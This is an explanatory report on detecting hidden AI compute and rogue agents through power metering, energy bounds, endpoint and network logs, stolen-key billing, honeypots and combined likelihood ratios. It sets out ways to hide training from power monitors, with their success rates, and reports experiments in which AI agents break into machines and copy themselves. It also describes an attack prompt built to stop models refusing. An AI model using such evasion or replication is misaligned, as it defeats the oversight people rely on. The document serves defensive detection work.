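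Large training runs have a slower rhythm that can still be measured from outside the machine. About once a second, thousands of GPUs calculate together, then exchange results and wait for each other. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) includes real traces in which all the GPUs reduce their power together while they synchronise. Inference has no such shared schedule, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes its power variations as random.

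In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for this rhythm in simulated meter readings. They adapted a model of training power from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) and wrote their own model of inference. A slow component or a hot GPU can change how long each training step takes, so the rhythm drifts and a search for one fixed frequency loses it. They instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

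The tracker divides five minutes of readings into N = 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

V = (1/N) max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}| ]

Here k_j is the frequency band the path occupies in frame j, and L(k_j, j) is the logarithm of how far that band's power exceeds the typical level in the frame. The second sum subtracts a penalty λ for every band the path moves between frames. Training scores high because one strong frequency persists and moves slowly. Inference also has strong frequencies, but a path that followed them would have to jump between bands, and the penalty would lower its score.

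With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every simulated run with little or moderate drift and 96% of runs with the most drift. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with little drift but 23% with moderate drift. The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection dropped to 32%, because each average spans about one full cycle and smooths it away.

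#### What hiding costs

The researchers tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm across 46 settings, and the tracker detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of them. Inserting random idle time hid at most 24% of runs and made training take 159% longer per token. Varying the amount of work in each step was more effective. An extreme form hid 55% of the five-minute observations without slowing the GPUs, but the model learned less from each token and needed 267% more compute to reach the same quality. Another form hid 73% and needed 93% more compute. Both compute increases come from a model of only 30 million parameters, and nobody has measured them at frontier scale.

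An inspector can watch for much longer than five minutes. A 1% false-alarm rate per observation would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, so the researchers used a test that accumulates evidence across observations and limits the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1% per day-long run. Within six hours, the test detected every run that used the first form of variation. It detected 87% of runs that used the second form within a day, and some of the rest would probably have gone undetected however long the inspector watched.

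#### Other rhythms, and missing data

A tracker for periodic loads can also flag ones that aren't training. The researchers simulated several, including a regular pattern of inference requests and an oscillating power controller. Classifiers that used more features than the tracker did still labelled at least 97% of these traces as training. Overnight batch inference, in which a model works through a long queue of documents, might cause the same error.

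A battery between the GPUs and the meter could remove the rhythm of training from the readings. Data centres have a legitimate reason to install one, because power swings can disturb the electricity grid. The utility Southern Company already limits a site's power oscillations to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* That range includes the rhythm of training, so checking compliance requires a meter fast enough to track it. The rule may therefore encourage operators to install fast enough meters, but also to smooth out the signal an inspector would look for. An inspector could avoid this problem by placing a meter on the GPU side of the battery.

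All these detection rates depend on the simulation. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* says that researchers can't confirm real facility signatures without proprietary data. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) offers open recordings of GPU power, but they don't replace measurements at a building's supply.

### How much hidden work an energy reading allows

Tracking a rhythm works only for synchronised training, but every computation uses energy, including inference. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the same three researchers ask how much hidden work could go unnoticed if an inspector knows a GPU's total energy use and the amount of declared work it did. They use these quantities:

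- T is the length of the observation, and F is the GPU's top speed, in operations per second, in the number format of the declared work.
- C_dec and C_hid are the numbers of declared and hidden operations.
- h = C_dec/(FT) is the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses.
- r_lo and r_hi are the lowest and highest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, and r_hid is the lowest cost of a hidden one.
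- E₀ is overhead energy, such as idle power, and ΔP is the range within which the overhead power could lie.
- γ is how many times faster the GPU runs in the hidden work's number format.
- β is the largest amount of hidden work that the reading can't rule out, as a fraction of FT.

If declared operations cost r_dec each and hidden ones cost r each, the total energy is:

E = r_dec C_dec + r C_hid + E₀

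The inspector doesn't know r_dec or E₀. An honest run could use as much as r_hi C_dec plus the highest possible overhead, so any total up to that level looks innocent. The worst case for the inspector is that the declared work was actually cheap (r_lo), the overhead was at its minimum and each hidden operation cost only r_hid. The hidden work can then use all the energy in between:

C_hid ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) C_dec + ΔP T] / r_hid

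Dividing by FT gives the energy limit:

β_energy = h (r_hi − r_lo)/r_hid + ΔP/(r_hid F)

Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which gives the capacity limit β_capacity = γ(1 − h). The bound β is the smaller of the two limits.

#### A worked case

The researchers measured these values on an A100. A declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending partly on the numbers it multiplied. The hidden operation that used the least energy, in an 8-bit format, used 0.51 picojoules. The overhead power could vary by 41.2 watts. The A100's published top speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and twice that for 8-bit, so γ is 2.

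Suppose the declared work uses 20% of the GPU, or 62.4 trillion operations a second. Its energy use is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules per operation, or 68 watts in total. The overhead adds 41 watts, so 109 watts could go to hidden work without raising suspicion. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that is enough for 214 trillion operations a second, or 0.69 of F. The free time would allow 1.6 times F, so energy is the tighter limit and β is 0.69.

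| Declared use of the GPU (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

More declared work makes the extra power from hidden work easier to disguise, because the inspector has to allow for uncertainty in how much energy each declared operation uses. It also leaves the GPU less time for hidden work. The amount of hidden work possible peaks at about 42% declared use, where these two effects balance.

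#### What 1.16, 0.41 and 0.059 mean

The worst case of 1.16 means the reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the GPU could do in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run faster. This upper limit assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the evader at once. The energy figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful.

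A demonstration compared an honest run, on numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply, with a run that used numbers that take less and put the saved energy into hidden operations. The two runs used almost the same energy, although the second did hidden work worth 0.41 of the GPU's capacity. The true worst case for this kind of inspection therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The inspector needs much more to reach the bound of 0.059. Re-running the declared work on trusted hardware narrows the range of energy it could have used and reduces the bound to 0.34. Assuming that the hidden work consists of realistic AI calculations, which used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation in the researchers' tests, reduces it to 0.071. Ruling out the low overhead of a cold GPU brings it to 0.059. The re-run helps only if the inspector can also observe the GPU's clock speed, and no method for doing that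 is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1. The researchers also assumed, rather than measured, how closely results from one set of hardware would match those from another.

The assumption about realistic AI calculations suits a rogue agent because it has to run a language model. The formula gives about 0.40 with that assumption alone and no re-run.

Even a bound of 0.059, or 5.9%, could leave room for nearly six very active agents. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that such an agent uses five million tokens a day. By a common rule of thumb, a model does two operations per parameter for each token, so a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 1% of one A100's 16-bit capacity to run the agent. This comparison best fits an agent whose requests a busy server processes together with other customers' requests. An agent with a GPU to itself would use far more energy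 per token and be easier to spot.

### Where a meter could help find a rogue agent

The four studies are about an inspector checking an operator who wants to hide something. A rogue agent more often runs on machines whose owner, such as a cloud company or university, doesn't know it is there and would like to find it. A cooperative owner can supervise the reference recording and say when each machine should be idle. But the agent may already be running when the owner makes that recording. Its activity would then count as normal in the check, which is the silent failure Kimpson produced with training. Making the recording on a newly installed machine, before it joins the network, would avoid this.

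Power metering is most promising for detecting a rogue workload on a machine that does few kinds of work, especially one that should be idle at night. The GPUs running Luo and colleagues' coding agent drew about 650 watts more while it generated text than while it waited, an increase that an ordinary power meter could detect on a supposedly idle server. On a busy server, the same agent could be indistinguishable from a small rise in legitimate demand.

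Cloud tenancies are harder to check because tenants can run almost anything and rarely declare it in detail. Kimpson notes that every declared workload has to be in the reference, but he didn't test how the effort of recording them grows with their number. His experiments used one GPU and one model, and nobody has tested the check on a GPU that several tenants share.

The building-level tracker has a different problem with small workloads. In its hardest dilution test, the hidden training run drew 20% of the site's AI power. A two-GPU workload draws 2.8 kilowatts including overheads, less than 1.5% of the 190 to 230 kilowatts that *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* gives for a single rack of recent NVIDIA hardware. An agent that fine-tuned itself on one GPU would also lack a strong power rhythm, because it would not pause to synchronise with other GPUs. On a single A100, the rhythm changed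 the power by only about 0.4%. The tracker would be more useful against an agent that had taken over thousands of GPUs to train a successor.

Probes on individual GPUs could detect smaller workloads, but a large operator would need many of them. Gargiulo and Kulp say that a probe requires physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site, though they don't estimate the price. At Kimpson's sampling rate, each probe produces about 35 gigabytes of raw readings a day, so probes on 10,000 GPUs would produce 345 terabytes a day. Operators would have to process the readings beside the machines and keep only the summaries. The computer processing the readings also has to be separate from the network it monitors, or an intruder could still falsify them.

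Operators could start with the power strips already in many racks, which report each outlet's draw every few seconds or minutes. These readings are too infrequent to identify training by the rhythm of its power draw, but they can show that a server was busy through the night when its owner expected it to be idle.

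## Finding AI on compromised machines and through stolen model accounts

If a server draws power all night when it should be idle, its owner's security staff can list the running programs, read the files and record the connections. A cloud operator usually can't do this with a tenant's machine. The evidence depends on where the intruder's model runs. A model hosted on the victim's machine leaves very large files there and occupies GPU memory while it is loaded. An intruder who uses a stolen key to reach a commercial model leaves neither sign, because the model runs on the provider's GPUs.

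| | Model hosted on the victim's machine | Model reached with a stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Tens or hundreds of gigabytes of weights, and a program to run them | At most a small program that directs the agent |
| GPU | Memory full even between tasks | No change on the victim's GPUs |
| Network | One large transfer, then small messages between machines that share the model | Requests to the provider, from wherever the thief is |
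| Cost to the victim | Electricity and lost capacity, or rent for extra cloud servers | Charges for tokens |
| Who can see most | The machine's owner | The provider, and whoever reads the bill |

### What two experiments left for a defender to find

In 2026 two research groups let AI agents break into test machines and install copies of themselves there. Air and colleagues put each agent on one machine and told it to take over another. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an agent into a closed network that imitated a company's and let it run for seven days without human help. They repeated this 15 times.

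| | Air and colleagues (May) | Guan and colleagues (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Test network | One target at a time, and one chain of four servers on three continents | 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and smart devices |
| Models | Qwen models copying themselves; Claude and GPT models installing Qwen | One unnamed open-weight model from 2025 |
| Hardware for the model | One A100 or two H100s | One GPU with 80 GB of memory |
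| Success | Working copy in 19% of runs (larger Qwen), 33% (27-billion-parameter Qwen), 33% (GPT-5.4) and 81% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Agent running on 20 of the 33 machines on average |
| Speed | Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes, in the chain | About five days to reach half the network |

The success rates that Air and colleagues report exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and it succeeded in only 7% of all runs when those refusals are counted.

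Many of the failed runs would still have left evidence. The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 30 runs but got a copy working in only nine. A defender who searched only for running models would have missed the other 21 break-ins. The 27-billion-parameter model gained control in 28 runs and copied its weights in 27, but got the copy running in only 16. In the other 11 runs where it copied the weights, a search for large files would have found them on the disk, but a GPU monitor would have detected nothing because no model was running.

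Guan and colleagues list several traces that their agent consistently left. Infected machines made regular connections on unusual network ports, and the agent added its own login keys to machines it had taken over and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. Only 44% of its attempts to gain administrator rights succeeded. The others failed mostly because the model wrote faulty code, and on a monitored network each failure would give the defender another chance to notice the agent.

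The connections between infected machines may be the most useful trace. Most of the 33 machines had no GPU, so the copies on them had to send prompts to a model elsewhere, and each new target took hundreds of model calls. A security camera normally has no reason to exchange text with another computer hundreds of times. The pattern of connections could differ in a real outbreak, because the main runs used a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the agent installed and started its own model in 22 of 32 attempts.

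Neither network was well defended. Like Air and colleagues' targets, the machines in the June experiment had planted weaknesses and no defensive software. Every machine could also reach all the others, whereas careful companies divide their networks into separate parts, so the agents would probably spread more slowly on a real network. They might also be harder to find there, because Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would conceal the agent. Nobody tried to catch the agents in either experiment, so neither provides a detection rate.

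Five days to reach half a network is slow for a computer worm, and Guan and colleagues point out that this gives defenders longer to react. But it is still only half the median time to detect an intrusion, which is 10 days (a 2024 figure).

### Intruders who already use other people's GPUs

Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that Google suspects UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, of installing an open-weight model in cloud environments it had broken into. Detection therefore depended on the victims' own security controls. Those controls had been weak in some of the group's earlier intrusions, which research organisations failed to notice for more than a year. Ticong notes that research institutions already use so much computing that an extra workload is easy to overlook, and recommends tracing any unexplained GPU use to an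 approved project and a named user.

An intruder in a cloud account may leave clearer evidence in the account's command log than on any single machine. SecurityBrief US describes a case from Google in which someone used an exposed access token to get in, then turned on AI services, rented servers and requested a larger GPU quota. The owner could have noticed any of those commands before the first large bill.

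ShadowRay 2.0 shows that such thefts can be large and last a long time. In November 2025, the security firm Oligo Security reported that attackers were hijacking clusters that use Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work over many machines. Ray accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it, because its developers expect owners to keep it off the public internet. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. The attackers mostly used captured clusters to mine cryptocurrency and attack others. They kept processor use to about 60% and named their programs after ordinary system processes.

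An alarm that goes off only at full load would have missed that mining, and a rogue agent could also stay below full load. The attackers submitted their work through Ray's normal job system, where it looked like any other user's job. The owner's best check would have been to compare the cluster's jobs with the list of people allowed to use it.

### Processes and files

Endpoint detection software runs on each machine and records which programs start, what started them, which files they change and where they connect. This context often matters more than the program itself. The agents that Air and colleagues tested installed vLLM, an inference program that thousands of companies use. An engineer who starts vLLM after logging in is doing normal work, but if a public web server starts it, somebody has probably broken in through the website.

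Model weight files are so large that they are hard to overlook on an office computer. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Compressing it to four bits per parameter reduces that to about 14 gigabytes but lowers the model's quality somewhat. A search for unexplained files larger than 10 gigabytes might return only a handful of results on an accountant's machine.

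GPU memory use can reveal a hosted model even when GPU utilisation is low. By default, vLLM reserves about 90% of a GPU's memory when it starts and keeps it between requests. If an agent spends most of its time waiting for other programs, its GPU would show low average utilisation but nearly full memory. Most operating systems can also list which program holds the memory, so a defender can identify the process responsible.

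An intruder with administrator rights can change all of these records. Guan and colleagues saw their agent rewrite its own code several times after failed attempts, so they checked each machine independently instead of relying on the agent's logs. Companies can get similar protection by sending endpoint records to another computer as soon as the software produces them. The intruder may then stop new records from being sent but can't change the old ones, and an unexpected gap is a reason to investigate.

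#### When normal AI software looks like an intrusion

Endpoint detection works least well on the machines that a self-hosting AI needs most. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack on an AI container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) in Microsoft's cloud. Credentials were stolen 86 seconds after a malicious software package arrived, and nothing in between looked unusual.

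AI containers often download packages while they are running, which would be a warning sign on most other servers. They also request credentials from the cloud's internal identity service so they can fetch models and data. A malicious request for these credentials uses the same address and format as a legitimate one. Containers on GPU machines often run with privileged access to the hardware, so an intruder who controls the container may already control the whole machine.

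Sharma and Sedai report that package downloads happen thousands of times a day across working AI clusters and that security teams have learned to ignore these downloads. This is reasonable, because if a company saw 1,000 downloads a day and one malicious download a year, an alarm on every download would produce about 365,000 false alarms for each real one.

In the same data, about 51% of the identities (accounts that belong to programs) that Microsoft had observed on these systems were completely inactive. If one of them suddenly requests credentials, that is a more promising signal, because there is little normal activity to confuse with the intrusion. Companies could also delete unused identities, which costs less than monitoring them.

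### Flow records and encrypted traffic

Routers can keep flow records, which list the addresses, start time, duration and size of each connection but not its contents. An intruder who controls a server can't alter the router's record of that server's traffic, so flow records are a useful check on data collected on the server itself.

A 119-gigabyte copy of the larger Qwen model would take about 16 minutes to transfer over a fully used one-gigabit link. Backups can be just as large, but they usually run on a schedule between the same machines. In most successful runs, the agents that Air and colleagues tested copied the weights from the attacking machine. Some instead downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, although nobody had suggested it. In those cases, a router would record a download from a popular website, as it would for any engineer trying out a model,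 and no large transfer would link the two compromised machines.

An agent that uses a commercial model generates much less traffic, but the ratio of data sent to data received may help identify it. Many programs resend the agent's working history with every request because the model doesn't retain it between requests. The machine would then send far more than it receives, whereas a person browsing the web mostly receives data. This pattern could distinguish an agent from a person browsing, but not an unauthorised agent from a coding assistant that a company bought for its staff. Some providers also store the history, which removes the pattern.

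Known destinations are simpler to check. Darktrace's *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (2026) describes an AI gateway (a server that passes a company's requests to commercial models) that contacted cryptomining infrastructure after a break-in. That contact was suspicious on its own, while requests to a model provider would have been normal because the gateway was set up to send them.

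#### What Whisper Leak could infer

Encryption hides the words in a model's reply but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. Providers usually send replies a few words at a time, so an observer can measure many packets per reply. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether these measurements reveal the subject of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart.

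The classifiers separated the two groups almost perfectly for many models. McDonald and Bar Or also considered a more realistic case, in which only one conversation in about 10,000 concerns the chosen subject. For many models, they could set the threshold high enough that every flagged conversation was on that subject and still detect 5–20% of such conversations.

That 100% precision is uncertain because the set of unrelated questions was too small to rule out a low but important false-positive rate. Even if the researchers had tested the classifier on all 11,700 and made no errors, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,900, by the statistical rule used earlier for fleet searches. At that rate, and with a detection rate of 20%, only about 7% of flags would be correct when the subject appears once in 10,000 conversations. The result shows that the signal is strong, but the precision at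 realistic base rates is still poorly known.

The low detection rate would matter less for an agent than for a person who asks one question. If a classifier caught 5% of an agent's requests and the misses were independent, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of 90 requests. Choosing what to look for is a bigger problem. A defender can write examples of a subject such as money laundering, but a rogue agent might spend its time on ordinary programming, and nobody has shown that a defender can tell from packet sizes whose instructions an agent is following.

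Providers are also weakening the signal to protect their customers' privacy. After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI added protections such as random padding, which makes packet sizes less informative. The researchers found that padding and two other protections weakened the attack but didn't stop it. The signal also largely disappears if the program asks for the whole reply at once.

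### Sommer and Paxson's argument about anomaly detection

Since defenders have no examples of a real rogue agent's traffic, they might train a system on normal traffic and investigate whatever departs from it. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why this approach had produced many research papers but few systems that companies used.

Sommer and Paxson's 2010 paper "Outside the Closed World" argued that machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has already seen than at recognising something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works if the examples cover all legitimate activity. On a network connected to the internet they don't, because people keep installing programs, joining projects and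 using new services.

Network traffic varies enormously even without intruders, and researchers lack realistic data for testing detectors. Analysts have to spend time investigating each false alarm. Even a correct alarm shows only that something is unusual, and an analyst still has to work out whether it is harmful, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. They advised looking for a narrow, well-understood kind of activity and finding out why a detector works before relying on it.

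Sixteen years later, better algorithms can learn more complicated patterns of normal traffic, but they can't learn the pattern of a legitimate activity that hasn't started yet. If anything, AI has made the problem worse, because companies are adopting agents that behave in ways that are new to their networks.

Anomaly detection may still work on machines with one job. A door camera sends video to one recorder, and a payroll server connects to a database and a bank. Their owners can list nearly everything these machines should do, just as Kimpson could for a GPU running a few known tasks. If the camera starts sending text to a GPU server, the alarm will probably be right. The same detector would do badly on a university's GPU cluster, where researchers try something new every week. A rogue agent has to put its model on a machine like those in the cluster, but it may be detected if it also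 uses single-purpose machines.

### Stolen keys and the bills they produce

Stolen model access is already a business. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises cases that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant investigated during 2026, some with bills of up to $1 million. In one, a thief ran up a bill of nearly $1 million by making more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, about 17 a second. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a faster case from the security firm CrowdStrike, in which an intruder sent almost 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed them down.

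A spending alarm would catch thefts like these, but not the $75-a-day agent described earlier. The thieves spend quickly because they resell the access and expect the victim to cancel the key. A rogue agent would last longer on the account of a company that already spends a lot.

Some signs appear before the spending starts. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had switched off its AI services and the intruder switched them on. A company that uses no AI models can set an alert for this and expect very few false alarms. In CrowdStrike's case, the intruder was first refused access to the models and had to get wider permissions, which also leaves log entries. Thieves also test stolen keys, though at least one group used requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts.

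Resale makes it harder to work out who is using a stolen account. Google found services that collect stolen keys and sell access to subscribers, one of them for about $60 a month. The model provider then sees requests from many subscribers at once under one victim's key. A rogue agent could be one of those subscribers without having stolen anything itself.

Companies can make the use of stolen keys easier to recognise by giving each program its own key and spending limit. If requests for computer code start arriving on a translation tool's key at three in the morning, the company can cancel that key without stopping its other programs. If fifty programs shared one key, those requests would be hidden among all the others.

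### The agent that Symantec's decoy recorded

A defender can also set up a honeypot, a decoy that has no legitimate users, so nearly every request it receives is worth examining. In 2026 the security firm Symantec ran one that posed as an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, the honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were attempts to find usable models, try stolen keys or read configuration files.

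One request contained the complete instructions for an attack agent to look for new targets, break into them, steal data and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. The agent was to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, and the request defined about 74 tools for it to use. The agent's operators had expected the request to reach a working model, which would have planned the attacks at its owner's expense.

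People were behind this agent. They had written its instructions, including passages meant to stop a commercial model from refusing, and the miners would have earned them money. The workload would still count as rogue under the definition used here, because the owner of the hijacked model had not agreed to it. It is not evidence of an AI that escaped on its own initiative, despite headlines such as TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. ("Skynet" was the operators' own name for one set of instructions.)

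The case is also better evidence of what the operators wanted than of what their agent achieved. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the honeypot did not run the attacker's tools. TechRadar acknowledges that Symantec's report, published on 21 October, doesn't give the number of attackers or successful break-ins. Nobody knows whether the agent ever completed even 1,000 steps.

Two other firms have recorded similar attempts. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an intruder who used exposed AI servers to direct an agent against a French online shop, with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps. In June 2026, Sysdig observed another attacker using exposed models to supply the reasoning for an automated hacking tool. Three firms have now seen the method independently, although all three sell protection against it.

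The decoy could capture the agent's instructions, which is the most useful detail for a defender. An agent has to send its instructions to whatever model does its reasoning, so the owner of a hijacked model server who logs requests could see the agent's goals, tools and targets in plain text. A request that defines 74 hacking tools would be easy to spot on a server that normally answers questions about train times. The company under attack sees only the scans and break-in attempts, and may never learn whose model planned them.

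### Machines nobody monitors

Many model servers have no one reading their logs. Sysdig cites a count, published in January 2026 by the security firms SentinelOne and Censys, of about 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models. The servers were in more than 130 countries. The count covered 293 days, so fewer servers were reachable at any one time. Ollama also runs on ordinary laptops, and many of these machines could host only small models.

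Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, a training organisation, blames "haphazard deployment" for exposed models in IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026). Companies in a hurry to use AI leave a model open so that employees can reach it easily, and don't realise that strangers can too. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that the security firm GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions on its own decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Some visitors asked how many states there are in the United States, because models answer differently enough for the reply to help identify them. If an owner finds that question in a model's log, someone has probably added the model to a list of exposed systems.

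A rogue agent that uses an exposed model server leaves less evidence than one that installs its own model. The owner has already installed the weights and the inference program, so even a careful search of the disk would find nothing new. The only changes are extra requests from unfamiliar addresses, a busier GPU and perhaps slower replies. Requiring a password would prevent most such use, and it would take the owner far less work than trying to detect it.

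Most cameras, printers and home routers can't run endpoint detection software, and intruders know it. A day after Symantec's decoy received the agent's instructions, another request delivered a hidden mining script that seemed to be written for camera servers. These devices are too weak to host a capable model, but they can run the small program that directs an agent, as some did in the experiment by Guan and colleagues. The model still has to run on a GPU somewhere, so a defender who can't inspect the camera may be able to follow its connections to a machine that someone monitors.

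The hardest machines to check are those with a powerful GPU and an inattentive owner, such as a workstation in a university laboratory or a cloud server left over from a finished project. Internet-wide scans like those SentinelOne and Censys used can find such a machine only if it accepts connections from the internet. An agent that had installed its own model would not need to accept outside connections, so the scans would miss it.

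## Combining signals and investigating an alarm

Many honest cloud customers run their GPUs all night, work for a company that is three weeks old, or send a hundred gigabytes to another provider. Far fewer do all three, so an operator can reach much higher precision by combining these weak signs than by using any one alone. But multiplying them together, the simplest way to combine them, overstates the evidence when the signs have a common cause.

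### How weak signs add up

The likelihood ratio of a sign is how much more often it appears with a rogue workload than with a legitimate one:

likelihood ratio = (share of rogue workloads with the sign) / (share of legitimate workloads with the sign)

For a test, the likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which was about 32 in the fleet search. An investigator takes the odds that an account is rogue before seeing any evidence and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio for each sign. This is correct only if the signs are independent both among honest customers and among rogue accounts. For example, honest customers who show one sign must be no more likely than other honest customers to show another.

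Suppose one account in 100,000 is rogue and the operator looks for the signs below. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Sign | Rogue accounts | Honest accounts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs busy day and night from the first week | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Company less than a month old | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| More than 100 gigabytes sent to another provider in a day | 50% | 1% | 50 |

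The ratios multiply to 30,000, which turns odds of 1 to 99,999 into about 0.3 to 1, a probability of about 23%. In a cloud with a million accounts, ten would be rogue. About two of the ten would show every sign (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 is 18%), and so would about six honest accounts (0.02 × 0.03 × 0.01 is six in a million), so the operator would have only about eight cases to investigate.

It would also miss eight of the ten rogue accounts. To avoid this, the operator can score every account on all the evidence, including signs that are absent. Half of the rogue accounts make no large transfer, compared with 99% of honest ones, so the absence of a transfer roughly halves the odds that an account is rogue. A new company with constantly busy GPUs and no large transfer would have about a 0.3% probability of being rogue. Investigators can then work down the list from the most suspicious account for as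 long as they have time.

### When signs have a common cause

A start-up might try a provider on free credits, run its new service around the clock and copy its model elsewhere when the credits run out. It would show every sign in the table for one innocent reason. Suppose 300 honest accounts in the million do this, rather than six. The joint ratio is then 18% divided by 0.03%, or 600, and the probability falls from 23% to about 0.6%. The individual ratios are still correct, but the operator has treated three effects of being a new company as independent evidence.

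Signs can also overlap because they come from the same measurement. GPU power, temperature and utilisation all tend to rise with load, so three alarms from NVML may reflect one rise in load. An analyst's suspicion is another cause of overlap. Someone who already distrusts an account searches it more thoroughly, and may find oddities that an equally thorough search would find in most accounts.

An operator can avoid multiplying ratios by counting how many honest accounts show the whole combination of signals. Nobody has a sample of rogue accounts for comparison, but at most 100% of them can show the combination, so the honest count still limits the joint ratio. If 0.03% of honest accounts show it, the joint ratio can't exceed about 3,300. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, the probability that an account showing the combination is rogue then can't exceed about 3%, however rogue agents behave. The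 prior is still a guess, and one ten times higher would raise a 0.6% probability to nearly 6%.

Security firms already combine signals to detect cryptomining. Datadog's *Crypto miner process observed* documents a rule that raised an alarm when it detected a single mining program. In May 2026, Datadog announced it was replacing this rule with one that combines several mining signals. It calls the new rule "higher-fidelity", but this is a vendor's description rather than a measured error rate.

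### The order of an investigation

Investigators should copy the evidence first, because some of it disappears quickly. A machine's memory may hold an agent's instructions and keys, and it is lost when the machine shuts down. Flow records and telemetry last only until the operator's systems overwrite them. If the operator's contract or a court order allows it, the operator can usually copy a virtual machine's disk from outside, and sometimes its memory. Alibaba Cloud advises customers with a deep-rooted or recurring mining infection to back up their data and reset the system disk. That should restore the service, but a backup of only the business files would not preserve the intruder's program.

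The next step is to ask the tenant. Google Cloud's *Execution*, a guide to handling cryptomining alerts, advises investigators to contact the machine's owner and then confirm what is running. If somebody has stolen the account, one phone call to the real customer may be enough to confirm it. A reply is weaker evidence when the tenant is the suspect, because a language model can write a convincing email claiming that the workload is a customer-service assistant.

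Likelihood ratios measure the difference, again with invented figures. If 90% of honest tenants and 80% of rogue ones could send a plausible email, receiving one multiplies the odds that the tenant is rogue by about 0.9, which barely changes them. If 90% of honest tenants but only 5% of rogue ones could arrange a live conversation with a director whose identity the operator had checked, that conversation would reduce the probability that the tenant is rogue from 23% to under 2%.

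The operator can then compare the tenant's answer with its billing records and NVML readings. On a machine that runs only a few tasks, the operator can also use a signature check, which flags activity that differs from the declared work.

Alibaba Cloud's *CWPP security alerts* recommends a similar comparison for suspicious activity that resembles routine work. Staff check whether the activity was a scheduled operation. If it was, they add it to an allowlist, and otherwise they treat the alert as urgent. An allowlist saves investigators from checking the same program every week, but if they add a program because a rogue tenant vouched for it, the list will hide the workload from then on.

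Investigators then match timestamps across logs from different systems, such as the firewall, the control plane and the GPUs. If a program starts just before each suspicious connection, that program may be the source. Clocks on different machines can differ by a few seconds, so investigators have to allow some margin.

Matches can also occur by chance. If an agent runs code 10% of the time, one unrelated alert has a 10% chance of occurring while it does, and five independent alerts have a 1 in 100,000 chance of all doing so. But if hundreds of agents share the servers, at least one will be running code at almost any moment. The investigator then needs a machine address or job number as well as the time.

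### Cutting off a workload or continuing to watch it

The last step is to decide whether to isolate the workload. Let p be the probability that it is rogue, C the cost of wrongly cutting off an honest customer, and D the extra damage a rogue workload would do if the operator waited. Cutting it off is the better choice when:

pD > (1 − p)C

In other words, the odds of a rogue workload must exceed C/D. Suppose, with invented figures, that a day's interruption costs an honest customer $50,000 and a day's delay lets a rogue workload do $1 million of damage. The operator should then act when the probability is above about 5%. In the earlier example, it would cut off the account at 23% and leave it running at 0.6%, so the decision depends on whether the operator noticed that the signs overlap.

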